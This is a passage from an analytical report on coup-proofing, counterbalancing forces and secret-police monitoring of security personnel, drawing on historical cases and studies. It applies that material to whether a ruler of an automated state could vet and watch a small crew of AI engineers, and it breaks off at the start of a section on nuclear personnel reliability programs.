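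The result could also arise because the United States sends more trainers to countries that are already unstable, or because ambitious officers are more likely to get places on the courses. It is also unclear which skills matter. Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, object that most studies lump all foreign training together and pay little attention to what soldiers learn. A course on commanding a brigade seems more useful to a plotter than one on repairing radar, though the radar course might be more useful if the plotters were an operating crew.

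### Trading coups for civil wars

Powell's main argument is that rulers who coup-proof reduce their risk of a coup but raise their risk of civil conflict. His data cover 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. He measures coup-proofing by the effective number of ground forces, leaving out navies and air forces that have no ground troops. With other factors at their median, the chance of a new civil conflict each year is 1.1 percent for a country with one such force, 1.8 percent with two, 3.2 percent with three and 5.9 percent with four.

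These estimates are imprecise. In the underlying model, each extra force multiplies the odds of conflict by about 1.7, with a margin of error from roughly 1.06 to 2.8. In some of Powell's alternative calculations, the result is statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level. A conflict counts if it causes as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, so many of these are small wars.

The cases make the link more believable. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire, refused to send his best units against rebels because their job was to protect him. Zaire's air force once accidentally bombed its own ground troops. Muammar Gaddafi didn't let Libya's regular army form division-level commands. The army had to improvise them in the field against Chad, and it lost despite having far better weapons. In Guinea, Sékou Touré put illiterate soldiers in command of army units.

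De Bruin found that counterbalancing can lead to civil war more directly. Few coup attempts turn into civil wars, but the risk is higher when an armed counterweight is there to fight back. Counterbalancing works because these forces are willing to resist a coup, but their resistance also makes failed coups bloodier. De Bruin contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that became a civil war.

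Rulers may look for other ways to make up for a weak army, a possibility Cameron Brown, Christopher Fariss and Blake McMahon examined in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (2016). Autonomous weapons would be an obvious substitute today because they offer fighting power without more officers, but they would also make the ruler more dependent on whoever maintains them.

### Wagner and the Rapid Support Forces

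Two armed forces outside the regular army turned on the state in 2023. Wagner, a private military company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, was fighting for Russia in Ukraine. In June the defence ministry told all such groups to sign contracts with it by July 1, and Prigozhin refused. On June 23 and 24 his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several aircraft and met little resistance on the ground. Prigozhin turned back after the president of Belarus brokered a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later. He had said he wanted to remove the defence minister, not Putin, so the mutiny may not qualify as an attempted coup.

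Wagner is an imperfect example of counterbalancing because the Kremlin had used it mainly to fight abroad. Russia's domestic counterweight was Rosgvardia, a national guard that Putin created in 2016 and put under his former bodyguard. Rosgvardia did not stop Wagner's column during the June 2023 mutiny, and a few days later its commander said it would get tanks and other heavy weapons.

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces are a clearer case. President Omar al-Bashir's government formed them in 2013 out of militias from Darfur, and he came to rely on them as a counterweight to the army. When mass protests threatened him in April 2019, their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, helped the army remove him and became deputy head of the new ruling council. In 2021 the two forces together overthrew the transitional government. They then disagreed over how quickly the army should absorb the Rapid Support Forces,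 with the army wanting about two years and Dagalo wanting ten. They went to war in April 2023.

A rival force protects a ruler only while its commander expects to lose from a coup. Bashir's protection failed because the army could offer Dagalo a better job. Wagner and the Rapid Support Forces both rebelled when the regular military was about to absorb them. Fear of losing its independence, which is supposed to make a rival force resist plotters, can also lead it to fight the government.

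### Rulers who expect trouble

Powell cites a large cross-national study by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, which found that regimes at higher risk of a coup have more coup-proofing units. When a coup attempt soon follows the creation of a new security force, the force may have angered the army, or the ruler may have created it in response to signs of a coup. De Bruin argues that the force provokes the attempt but, according to The Strategy Bridge, admits that her data can't rule out the other explanation. If rulers are reacting to a threat they already see, counterbalancing is better for them than it looks.

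The data could also make counterbalancing look more effective than it is. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) compared how counterbalancing changed in regimes that had a failed coup with how it changed elsewhere (a difference-in-differences design), and found that dictators counterbalanced more after a failed coup, though the effect was moderate. By then many of the most likely plotters are dead, in prison or abroad, so the next few years might be quiet whatever the new force does.

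In *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects*, Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster found that between 1976 and 2005 leaders imitated the counterbalancing of countries with a similar history of coups. Leaders who copy aren't reacting only to plots at home, which makes it a little fairer to compare countries that counterbalance with those that don't. But countries with similar histories probably have similar problems too.

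The records are unreliable because governments hide how they organize their forces. Milton Obote, the president of Uganda, complained that not even he knew the size and composition of his army when Idi Amin led it. Coup data also leave out cases where soldiers stand aside, which Paine's model suggests are the more common danger. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that could help test this.

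The evidence that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed is fairly solid, since it includes both statistics and individual cases that show the mechanism, but there is weaker evidence that these forces provoke coups.

### From armies to a crew of dozens

De Bruin's mechanism needs a second group of people who can resist, and an automated state might not have one. A guard with rifles could retake a control room, but it could not tell whether the engineers had altered a model before they left. To check that, the ruler would need a second technical crew with enough access to inspect the system and take it over. This would double the number of people who could betray the regime. At the one-in-a-thousand yearly risk per person used earlier, the chance of at least one disloyal person would rise from 2 to about 4 percent. The ruler would also have to find twice as many engineers, who are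 scarce. Software could do some of the checking, but people would have to build and maintain it.

A plot also becomes easier to organize, because people who share a control room meet every day without attracting the attention that commanders of separate forces do when they meet.

Money should work better in a small crew. Bove and Rivera report that higher spending per soldier goes with fewer coup attempts, and a ruler can afford to spend far more on each of twenty engineers than on each of 200,000 soldiers. They also report that larger militaries have fewer attempts, which is less encouraging for the ruler, although no army in the data is anywhere near as small as twenty people. *Coups* (2025), which extends selectorate theory, also concludes that coups are more likely when the winning coalition is small or of intermediate size, because its members can be close to the point where they get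 the least out of the arrangement. A ruler who pays the crew lavishly may be able to avoid this.

The ruler has to empty all the other posts before relatives and clansmen can take over the few that remain. Harkness's findings suggest that this is the dangerous step, and so does De Bruin's result on new intelligence services, since an automated surveillance system is in effect a new intelligence service. During the changeover, the old officials and officers would still have their access and weapons, and they would know they were about to lose them. The ruler could keep them on full pay for years after the machines took over, but that would use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

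## Records of how regimes select and watch their own security personnel

Personnel files and secret police archives can show why a particular officer joined the ruler's most trusted unit, or how his superiors found out that he was planning to leave. Researchers mostly get to read these records only after the regime has fallen. Cross-national data lack this detail, but they can show whether regimes with rival forces suffer fewer successful coups.

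### Who joined Argentina's secret police

Intelligence Battalion 601 directed the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of Argentines between 1975 and 1983. Its officers came from the regular army, and many later returned to it. *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (Scharpf and Gläßel 2019) compares the 152 army academy graduates who served in the battalion with all the others who could have, using data on all 4,287 officers who graduated between 1947 and 1975.

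They measured achievement by an officer's rank in his graduating class, converted to a scale from 0 (top) to 100 (bottom) with the formula (rank − 1)/(class size − 1) × 100. After adjusting for age, army branch, home province and type of training, they estimated that an average infantry officer had a 2.5 percent chance of joining the battalion if he graduated at the top of his class and a 9 percent chance if he graduated at the bottom.

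In Argentina, mediocre army officers had their own reasons to apply to the secret police, whereas in models of the loyalty-competence trade-off the ruler picks such people on purpose. The army made officers retire if it passed them over for promotion too often. Those who had done badly at the academy rarely got the advanced training that led to senior posts, so they faced early retirement and poor prospects outside the army. Successful officers avoided secret police work because it was unpleasant, which left the others with little competition and a chance to show commitment. Members of the secret police battalion served 16 months longer on average than comparable officers and retired at higher ranks.

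Class rank explains only a small part of who joined, and more than nine in ten officers at the very bottom of their class never did. A poor academy record also doesn't prove that an officer was bad at intelligence work. Scharpf and Gläßel expect the link between low class rank and joining to be weaker where rival agencies compete on competence or where the work is less violent.

The mechanism would probably be weaker among engineers as well. A bad engineer may not be able to retrain a model, whereas a bad cadet can still kidnap people, and good engineers can find work elsewhere. The mechanism also needs a large hierarchy of people who are stuck. In a University of Copenhagen (2026) announcement of the pair's new book, Scharpf names the FBI and the US immigration agency ICE as places where staff cuts and new recruitment schemes create similar career pressure. Automating a state would mean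 much deeper cuts, so a ruler might find plenty of frightened officials eager to prove themselves during the changeover, but no large hierarchy would remain afterwards to supply more.

### Divided services know less

Rulers who organize their security services to prevent coups may learn less about the public. Greitens (2016) argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that guarding against coups calls for fragmented and socially exclusive services, with several uncoordinated agencies that do overlapping jobs and recruit from a narrow group, whereas guarding against popular uprisings calls for a single service that recruits widely.

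Fragmented agencies withhold information and report on one another instead of on the opposition. Exclusive agencies, which recruit from only some groups, have few contacts in the others. Because their agents don't know exactly whom to arrest, they arrest and kill more widely. Agencies that compete for the ruler's favour have a further reason to be brutal. Greitens compared Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, using rulers' diaries, agency papers and, as she said in the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*, more than 140 interviews. State violence fell in Taiwan over the 1950s, as the regime unified its security services, and rose in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, who divided his. She concludes that the regimes most afraid of their people use less violence against them, because they invest in surveillance early.

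Several political scientists who reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) criticized this argument. Risa Brooks points out that some communist regimes in Eastern Europe prevented coups with centralized services, which the party monitored closely. A ruler who prevented coups this way may look like one who never feared them, which would make the theory circular. Joseph Wright objects that Greitens counts multiple intelligence agencies as fragmentation in the Philippines but as inclusiveness in South Korea.

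If Greitens is right, merging every agency's records into one automated system should give the ruler better intelligence about the public. But it would also remove the rivals who might have reported that the people running the system were disloyal.

### How services watch their own staff

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, preferred to pick its own recruits rather than accept volunteers, who might be spies. Its cadre department, which handled personnel and vetting, kept a file on every employee and investigated their relatives and future spouses. Staff had to avoid private contact with Westerners, even family, and could travel to the West only on duty. The Stasi also vetted people outside its own ranks, including anyone with special powers, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the agency's files.

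Vetting happens before most people have had a chance to be disloyal, so the Soviet KGB also put its own officers inside the armed forces. These military counterintelligence officers reported to the KGB rather than to the unit's commander, so a commander plotting a coup had to hide it from someone whose career he did not control. Choulis (2021), in *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, cites an account that places them at every level down to the company, a unit of roughly a hundred soldiers. The KGB also had spies in the GRU, the military's intelligence service.

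These officers relied on informants among the soldiers. In some branches of the Soviet army, one serviceman in three informed for the KGB, according to a 1986 book that Choulis cites. Researchers could not check such figures in Soviet archives at the time, so this one may be far from accurate. Security services recruited informants with money or blackmail. Romania's secret police, for example, dropped criminal charges against people who agreed to help. The Stasi had informants in the ministries, in the army and among its own staff.

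Greitens calculates that East Germany had one internal security officer for every 166 inhabitants, or one officer or informant for every 67. In a population of about 16.4 million, that means roughly 99,000 officers and 146,000 informants. The usual count for 1989 is about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants. Between 12,000 and 13,000 Stasi officers handled these informants, an average of about fifteen each.

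Iraq relied more on agencies that watched one another. Greitens lists four under Saddam Hussein, coordinated only by him: General Security, Military Intelligence, General Intelligence and the Special Security Organization. The Special Security Organization guarded Saddam and watched the other agencies and Republican Guard officers. He put relatives in charge of it, first his son-in-law Hussein Kamel and later his son Qusay. Greitens gives Iraq one security officer per 5,090 inhabitants, or about 4,000 people, which seems low for four agencies. Wright criticizes her for giving no sources for these ratios.

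### Stiller and Teske

Werner Stiller, who worked in the science and technology sector of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service, fled to the West on the night of January 18 to 19, 1979, with secret papers from his department head's office, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Its *Sachstandsbericht über die Ereignisse nach der Flucht Werner Stillers* describes how a full-time informant who scouted students for the service approached him near the end of his physics degree in Leipzig. Stiller had looked like an ideal recruit, an ambitious student who had joined the ruling party to help his career.

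Werner Teske, a captain in the same sector, had a doctorate in economics. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, he missed academic work and lost interest in his job. He spent more than four years thinking about fleeing and hid official documents at home, including lists of agents' and couriers' addresses, according to the German periodical Zwie-Gespräch (1994). He had also been embezzling money since 1974. The Stasi-Mediathek notes that the Stasi discovered this only in August 1980 and arrested him the following month.

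Teske confessed he had considered escaping but insisted he had given up the idea. A military court convicted him of espionage and of preparing to desert. An executioner shot him in Leipzig on June 26, 1981, in East Germany's last execution. The Stasi removed his name from official documents and gave his wife and daughter new identities.

The Stasi had exceptional resources for watching people, yet it missed an officer who was about to leave and took six years to notice that an employee was stealing from it. It also killed an officer who had probably decided to stay. Such harsh punishment may deter some people, but it gives an officer who has already hidden documents no reason to admit it and ask for another job. Both officers had scientific or academic training, which a ruler would need in an operating crew. Two cases are too few to establish that people with this training are less loyal,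 and the archives can't show how many others the vetting deterred.

### Do secret police prevent coups?

Choulis studied autocracies from 1950 to 2010. He counted an agency as secret police only if it mainly targeted political opponents, answered directly to the leadership, kept its staff and operations secret, specialized in political intelligence and used violence. Such agencies existed in about a third of the country-years in his data.

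Autocracies with secret police were 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points less likely to experience a coup attempt in a given year, depending on the control variables. That difference is large given that attempts occurred in 6.1 percent of all country-years, but the estimates are uncertain. The range around the 2.7-point estimate runs from 0.5 to 4.8 points.

Choulis argues that secret police interrupt plots at the planning stage, whereas a presidential guard can respond only once the shooting starts. In 1965, Bulgaria's secret police intercepted the communications of senior officers planning a coup and arrested them before they could act. In 1996, Iraqi agents infiltrated a CIA-backed plot against Saddam and obtained one of the CIA's secure satellite sets.

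Countries with secret police might have had fewer coups anyway. In *Guardians of the Regime*, Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues (2025) studied what preceded the creation of 31 secret police agencies in 29 countries. Using a statistical method that drops variables with little predictive value, they found that successful coups in neighbouring countries helped predict a new agency, but earlier coup attempts against the regime itself did not. Rulers also needed money and a lot of personal power. Choulis's main calculations control for national income but not for personal power, so part of the effect he found may come from rulers who were already hard to overthrow.

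De Bruin found that new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, which seems to contradict Choulis. But her category includes ordinary intelligence services. She also studied the period just after a force is created, whereas Choulis compared countries with and without secret police. Setting up such an agency could be dangerous even if having one is useful.

The agency could also turn on the ruler. Choulis argues that this is rare because its agents have few other prospects and would face punishment under a new government. Zakharov's model suggests that engineers with scarce skills have better prospects elsewhere and are less likely to be punished by a new government.

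### What China's Zero Trust system did

Software can now do some of the work of informants. In the South China Morning Post article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, Chen (2019) described an anti-corruption system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies. The system, Zero Trust, combined government databases to map officials' relationships with family and friends.

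If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bought a car or bid for a government contract, the system calculated the probability of corruption and sent an alert if it passed a set threshold. The system could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it had received money for. Party inspectors had spent many hours tagging unusual patterns in the data to train it.

Most of the officials the system caught kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. It ran in only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote. One researcher told Chen that they had limited it to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, especially powerful ones. By early 2019, three local governments in Hunan province had switched it off. An inspector in Ningxiang, which still used it, said his agency was under enormous pressure. Some officials also questioned whether any law allowed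 a computer to access their data.

Chen's figures don't show that Zero Trust worked too well, as Gunitsky thinks it probably did. The 30 places where it ran made up about 1 percent of the country's administrative area. The 8,721 officials it had caught were about 0.6 percent of the more than 1.4 million people the party had disciplined nationwide since 2012. The comparison is rough because remote counties may have fewer officials to catch, but it gives no sign that the system outperformed ordinary inspectors.

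Similar monitoring continues elsewhere in China. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a system that analyzed bids for public contracts and led investigators to several cases of bribery and bid rigging.

Both systems looked for corruption, which is easier to find in records than disloyalty. Cross-checking accounts might well have exposed Teske's embezzlement in 1974, but it would not have revealed the papers in his flat. Stiller's career record made him look like a good party member.

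### Monitoring officials in democracies

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, draws on cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes to argue that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't fully see what they do or think. States are now collecting more data on their own officials, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems. A leader could then find and punish large numbers of officials who seem disloyal. Nagawa wants new legal protections for civil servants.

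Governments usually have ordinary reasons for collecting data on their own staff. In the United States, Just Security, a law and policy site, lists detecting spies and complying with laws on record-keeping and public access to information. It also warns that officials' emails are likely to end up in AI systems while the administration is testing federal workers' political loyalty. The advocacy group Democracy Forward reports that IT staff at the State Department have described new monitoring software on government computers. It says the administration has not explained how it will analyze the records or what it will do about workers whose views it dislikes.

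This is evidence that a government has the data and could misuse them, not that anyone has used AI to identify and dismiss disloyal officials. But a government that already stores every email for legal reasons could look for critics with little more than a new search, and those critics may never find out.

Nagawa is worried about officials who protect the public by refusing unlawful orders. A dictator would call these officials disloyal, so if she is right about what AI can do, her argument supports the small-crew hypothesis.

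### Watching twenty people or twenty thousand

Physical surveillance is much easier with a small crew. If it takes ten people to follow one engineer around the clock, a regime needs 200 watchers for a crew of twenty but 200,000 for a staff of 20,000, which is more than twice the Stasi's full-time workforce. With a crew that small, a ruler could also repeat everyone's vetting every year, much as nuclear forces do with people who handle warheads.

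Statistical monitoring doesn't get easier in the same way. Suppose, as before, that one person in a thousand turns disloyal each year, and that software classifies 99 percent of people correctly. Among 20,000 staff, it will raise about 220 alarms a year, of which 200 will be false. Among twenty staff, it will raise a false alarm about once every five years and a correct one about once every fifty. The regime can then investigate each alarm thoroughly, but about ten in eleven are still false, and a ruler who dismisses people on suspicion will mostly lose loyal engineers who are hard to replace.

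The software also needs examples to learn from. Zero Trust's developers had years of corruption cases, but a crew of twenty might never have had a traitor. Informants are also harder to use in so small a group. If one person in three informed, as the KGB supposedly managed in parts of the army, the crew would have six or seven informants, and the others would probably guess who they were.

A security officer can listen to soldiers talk without knowing how to fire a howitzer, but probably can't tell whether an engineer's bad update was a mistake or sabotage. The regime can therefore watch where its engineers go and whom they meet, but may have to trust other engineers to judge their work.

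The people who run the monitoring system have the best chance of escaping it, because they could exempt themselves or delete a colleague's alerts. Saddam Hussein dealt with this problem by putting relatives in charge of the agency that watched the others. A ruler could also put a son in charge of the monitoring system, but a son who couldn't read the logs would have to ask the engineers what was in them.

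## Political loyalty and technical skill in one-party states

When Communist parties took power, they had to choose between loyalty and technical skill in whole industries, much as a ruler does when deciding whether to put a son in charge of engineers. Few of their loyal members could design a turbine, and most of the people who could had worked for the old regime. Chinese Communists called this problem "red versus expert", where a "red" was politically reliable and an "expert" had professional training. In 1957 Mao Zedong called on officials to be both, but very few people in China were.

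When a mine flooded, a party official could not easily tell whether the engineer had flooded it on purpose, miscalculated, or asked for new pumps a year earlier and got no answer.

### Commissars and show trials

During the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution, the Red Army took on nearly 50,000 former tsarist officers because it had few commanders of its own. It paired commanders with commissars, party officials who had to countersign their orders. Leon Trotsky, who ran the army, also had officials record the names of officers' relatives so that the authorities could arrest them if an officer defected.

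A commissar could stop an officer from leading a regiment over to the enemy, but he usually couldn't judge a plan of attack, and requiring him to countersign orders slowed command. Soviet leaders repeatedly changed their minds about the requirement. They began to phase it out in 1925, brought it back in 1937 while Stalin was purging the army, and dropped it in 1940 after a badly fought war against Finland. They restored it weeks after the German invasion of 1941 and dropped it again in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad.

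Many factories had a similar arrangement, with a party member as director and an engineer trained under the tsars in charge of the machinery. In 1928 prosecutors put 53 engineers and managers from the mining town of Shakhty on trial in Moscow for conspiring with the mines' former owners to sabotage the economy. The court sent 34 to prison and sentenced 11 to death, though about half of the 11 escaped execution. At the Industrial Party trial two years later, prosecutors accused a group of economists and engineers of plotting a coup. Historians generally regard both plots as fabrications.

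The trials made it even harder to find out why machines broke. Soviet law treated careless work as possible sabotage, so an engineer who tried something new risked prison if it failed, and it was safer to do nothing without a written order. In June 1931 Stalin told managers to start winning over the old specialists. Even Leonid Ramzin, the chief defendant in the Industrial Party trial, kept working. The court sentenced him to death, but the government reduced this to ten years in prison. He developed a new type of boiler in custody and won a Stalin Prize in 1943.

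### Prison laboratories and the atomic bomb

The secret police later did this on a larger scale in sharashkas, prison laboratories where arrested scientists and engineers worked under guard. The inmates ate better than prisoners in labour camps and could hope for early release. Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, led the design of the Tu-2 bomber in one of them after his arrest in 1937. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the programme that launched Sputnik, worked under him there. The police had first sent Korolev to a gold-mining camp in the far north-east, which suggests that they looked for uses for people only after arresting them.

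A locked laboratory keeps an expert from fleeing or talking to outsiders, but guards can't tell whether someone has designed a wing badly. The authorities needed test flights to find that out. Tests would be less help with software meant to detect plots, because nobody can stage a real coup to see whether the software detects it.

In August 1945 Stalin gave the atomic project to Lavrentiy Beria, the longtime head of the secret police. Political credentials mattered little in the choice of scientists. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, joined the party only in 1948. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, had studied at Cambridge. His mother had settled abroad and his father had died in a Soviet camp, a family history that would have ruled him out for the Stasi, which investigated recruits' relatives.

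Beria kept the bomb designers in a closed town, surrounded by guards and informants. He could also have their work checked against American designs that Soviet spies had obtained without most of the physicists knowing. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American one. A ruler whose engineers are building something new has no existing design to check their work against.

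Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the committee that ran the Soviet atomic bomb project, complained to Stalin in 1945 that Beria, who headed it, was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the project. He was removed as head of his institute the following year but was not executed.

### Attacks on scientists in the Cultural Revolution

China's leaders also wanted to protect their weapons scientists, but for a time they couldn't control the attackers. During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, students and workers denounced "white experts", skilled people with the wrong politics. That August, after Red Guards ransacked an elderly scholar's home, Premier Zhou Enlai drew up a list of prominent people to protect.

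The list did not save Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist with a doctorate from the University of Birmingham and one of China's leading missile engineers. Workers from a rival faction beat him to death in Beijing on June 8, 1968. Zhou then ordered special protection for the most important missile scientists, but Zhao Jiuzhang, a founder of the satellite programme, killed himself that October after months of persecution.

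The damage from these attacks is hard to measure because the weapons programmes kept producing results. China tested a thermonuclear bomb in 1967 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Its first intercontinental missile flew in 1971 but did not complete a full-range test until 1980, and factional fighting in the missile ministry probably explains part of the delay.

### Separate careers for loyalists and experts

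A party can also give experts good jobs with little authority and keep the positions of power for loyal members. Walder (1995), in *Career Mobility and the Communist Political Order*, argued that China did this. Officials kept a political dossier on every urban citizen from middle school onwards, and party committees consulted it before approving anyone for a position of authority, even that of workshop foreman. People the party needed only for their skills did not face the same political screening.

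Walder's evidence came from a 1986 survey in one city, Tianjin, which recorded people's current jobs but not their earlier ones. Walder, Li and Treiman (2000), in *Politics and Life Chances in a State Socialist Regime*, used the full career histories of 3,087 urban adults from a 1996 national survey. They compared cadres (managers of middle rank or higher) with elite professionals (professional and technical staff of similar rank). After adjusting for education and family background, they found that party members were 5.3 times as likely as non-members to become cadres. Party members were 1.6 times as likely to become elite professionals, but this difference was not statistically significant.

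A college education made high school graduates six times as likely to become elite professionals but did not clearly help anyone become a cadre. During the Mao years, professionals were about a sixth as likely to join the party as people in ordinary jobs.

Only 119 people in these calculations entered the professional elite, so the estimate for them is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from no effect to an advantage of about 2.7 times, so party membership may have helped professionals somewhat. The gap between the two careers is still large, though it narrowed as party members' advantage in becoming cadres fell from 8.4 times under Mao to 2.9 times between 1988 and 1996.

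Walder and his co-authors think a shortage of graduates explains much of this. Only 5.9 percent of people in their sample born before 1960 had a regular college degree, compared with 19.1 percent in a similar Russian sample. China had too few graduates to fill its professional posts, so the party could not turn away the politically doubtful ones. Graduates may also have stayed away from the party because leadership posts exposed them to political suspicion.

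Parties may have been willing to employ professionals without demanding loyalty even when they had plenty of graduates to choose from. *Recruitment into the Eastern European Communist Elite* applied the same model to Russia and five other countries between 1949 and 1988 and found similar effects. If a scarcity of graduates were the main reason, countries with more of them should have demanded loyalty and education for both careers.

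Leaving technical work to experts and decisions to party members works only if the experts have little power. An engineer with doubtful politics could design a bridge because a party member decided whether to build it. But an engineer who retrains a surveillance model influences which people the police investigate, so a ruler can't separate the technical work from the power.

### Training people to be both

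A party with enough time can train loyal people to do the technical work. Walder and his co-authors cite figures showing that party members rose from 29 percent of Soviet factory directors in 1923 to more than 97 percent in 1936. In *Career Advancement as Party Patronage* (2001), Li and Walder found that Chinese people who joined the party young were more likely to receive sponsored adult education and later promotion. By 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body, had trained as engineers.

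Even someone who seems both red and expert can fall from favour. Ma Xingrui was a rocket scientist who ran China's main space contractor, then became party chief of Xinjiang and a member of the Politburo. The party expelled him in 2026 on corruption allegations. An opinion article in The Week, *The purge of Ma Xingrui and its political implications* (2026), connects his removal to the purge of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

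### Purges in China's missile force and defence industry

In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with officers from the navy and the air force. Outsiders had fewer ties to the people under suspicion, but also less experience with missiles. The party expelled the new commander, Wang Houbin, in October 2025. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026) calls the military purge the country's biggest in half a century. By late August 2026 it had left the military commission with two active members, including Xi, down from seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

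The campaign has also reached people with rare technical knowledge. In February 2026 the legislature expelled Liu Cangli, a former head of China's nuclear weapons research academy, and Luo Qi, a top nuclear engineer (Caixin, *China Ousts Three Senior Defense Industry Figures From Legislature*, 2026). A month later, experts in radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance disappeared from the roster of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Two days later, the profile of Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20 stealth fighter, vanished from another academy's website (Asia Society, *PLA Watch #18*, 2026). In June investigators announced a case against Bian Zhigang, then still a deputy head of the agency that coordinates weapons development (Zhang, *China targets face of international space cooperation in corruption crackdown*, 2026).

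Rulers are expected to overlook such failings in experts they can't replace, but these cases are weak evidence that Xi did not. A missing web page doesn't prove that someone was arrested. Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China’s Elite Engineering Academy* (2026) describes the three academicians as former executives, and Liu had left the weapons academy in 2024. Some of them may therefore have lost their protection because the state no longer needed them. Alternatively, they may have lost their jobs because investigators were already interested in them.

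The purge has deprived China's military of experienced officers. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many senior military posts. But leaving corrupt officers in place would also do harm. The Standard's *China removes 3 lawmakers with defence sector ties after top general probed* notes that the Pentagon has said corruption could be slowing China's military modernization. A missile force might be better off with inexperienced officers than with experienced ones who stole its maintenance budget.

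### Keeping AI researchers and programmers at home

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, senior academics and executives of state companies. In 2026 it extended these controls to private AI companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that firms asked top researchers to hand over their passports, starting with DeepSeek. By May, important AI staff at private companies including Alibaba needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

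The Chinese government stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI company started in China and based in Singapore, from leaving the country, and told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the company. Nusca (2026) suggests in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that such moves could make it harder for Chinese firms to attract and keep researchers.

In September, new Chinese border rules let the authorities ban citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes a consultancy that saw the rules as a sign that China is serious about stopping the transfer of key technology. Later that month the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing Bloomberg, reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even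 for short trips abroad. The approval requirement is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers.

Requiring permission for a family holiday is far milder than Trotsky's threat to arrest officers' relatives, but it also gives an expert a reason to come home. It does little to stop an unhappy researcher in Beijing from doing bad work.

Russia mostly used rewards, such as the tax breaks, special mortgages and draft deferments it introduced for the IT industry after February 2022. Gunitsky notes that the government also exempted IT workers from the wider mobilization Putin ordered that September. None of these benefits required workers to support the war. Many left anyway, and in December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said about a tenth of IT companies' employees had gone abroad and not returned. The government reduced the benefits as the emergency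 passed. In 2024 it stopped offering the mortgages in Moscow and St Petersburg, where many IT employees work, and in 2025 it began taxing IT companies' profits again, at a reduced rate.

### Does being hard to replace protect an expert?

Soviet leaders sometimes forgave even real disloyalty in a scientist they needed. The secret police arrested the physicist Lev Landau in 1938 over an anti-Stalin leaflet that he had apparently helped to write. Kapitsa, who had just made a discovery about liquid helium, told the government that only Landau could explain it. The police released Landau in 1939 on Kapitsa's personal guarantee, and Landau later did calculations for the atomic project.

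Regimes that relaxed their political demands on scientists usually replaced tests of belief with tighter physical control. The Soviet physicist Yulii Khariton did not have to join the party to design the bomb, but he couldn't leave the closed town where he worked without permission. Such cases may make it seem that regimes protected scientists more often than they did, because the scientists who survived became famous and many who didn't survive never had the chance to.

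In January 1938 the secret police executed Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, the director and chief engineer of the institute that developed Soviet rockets. Langemak had worked on the rockets for the Red Army's Katyusha launchers, which still entered service in 1941. The purge may have done more damage to long-range rocketry. After the war the Soviet Union began its missile programme by copying the German V-2, but the United States, which had no such purge, also relied on German designs.

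In 1938 Stalin had little reason to think that rocket engineers were as important as atomic physicists became in 1945. Being hard to replace helps an engineer only if the ruler knows it, and the engineer's own word is poor evidence because every engineer has a reason to claim to be irreplaceable.

A security service can also purge experts whom the ruler badly needs. While Russia was trying to keep its programmers, its security service arrested three senior scientists from one institute in Novosibirsk. The institute studies hypersonic flight, which Putin's newest missiles depend on. In 2024 courts sentenced two of the scientists, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, to 14 and 15 years for treason. Security officers get credit for catching traitors, but other people have to manage without the scientists. Colleagues wrote in a 2023 open letter that the best students were refusing to work at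 the institute and that its best young researchers were leaving science.

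## Nuclear personnel reliability programs and the limits of vetting

A government can take an expert it has doubts about off sensitive work without calling that person a traitor. The US armed forces routinely do this with people who handle nuclear weapons, through a personnel reliability program that screens them before they start and monitors them for as long as they stay. The program is probably the closest existing model for vetting an operating crew, because it covers skilled people who could do enormous damage.

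### How the American program works

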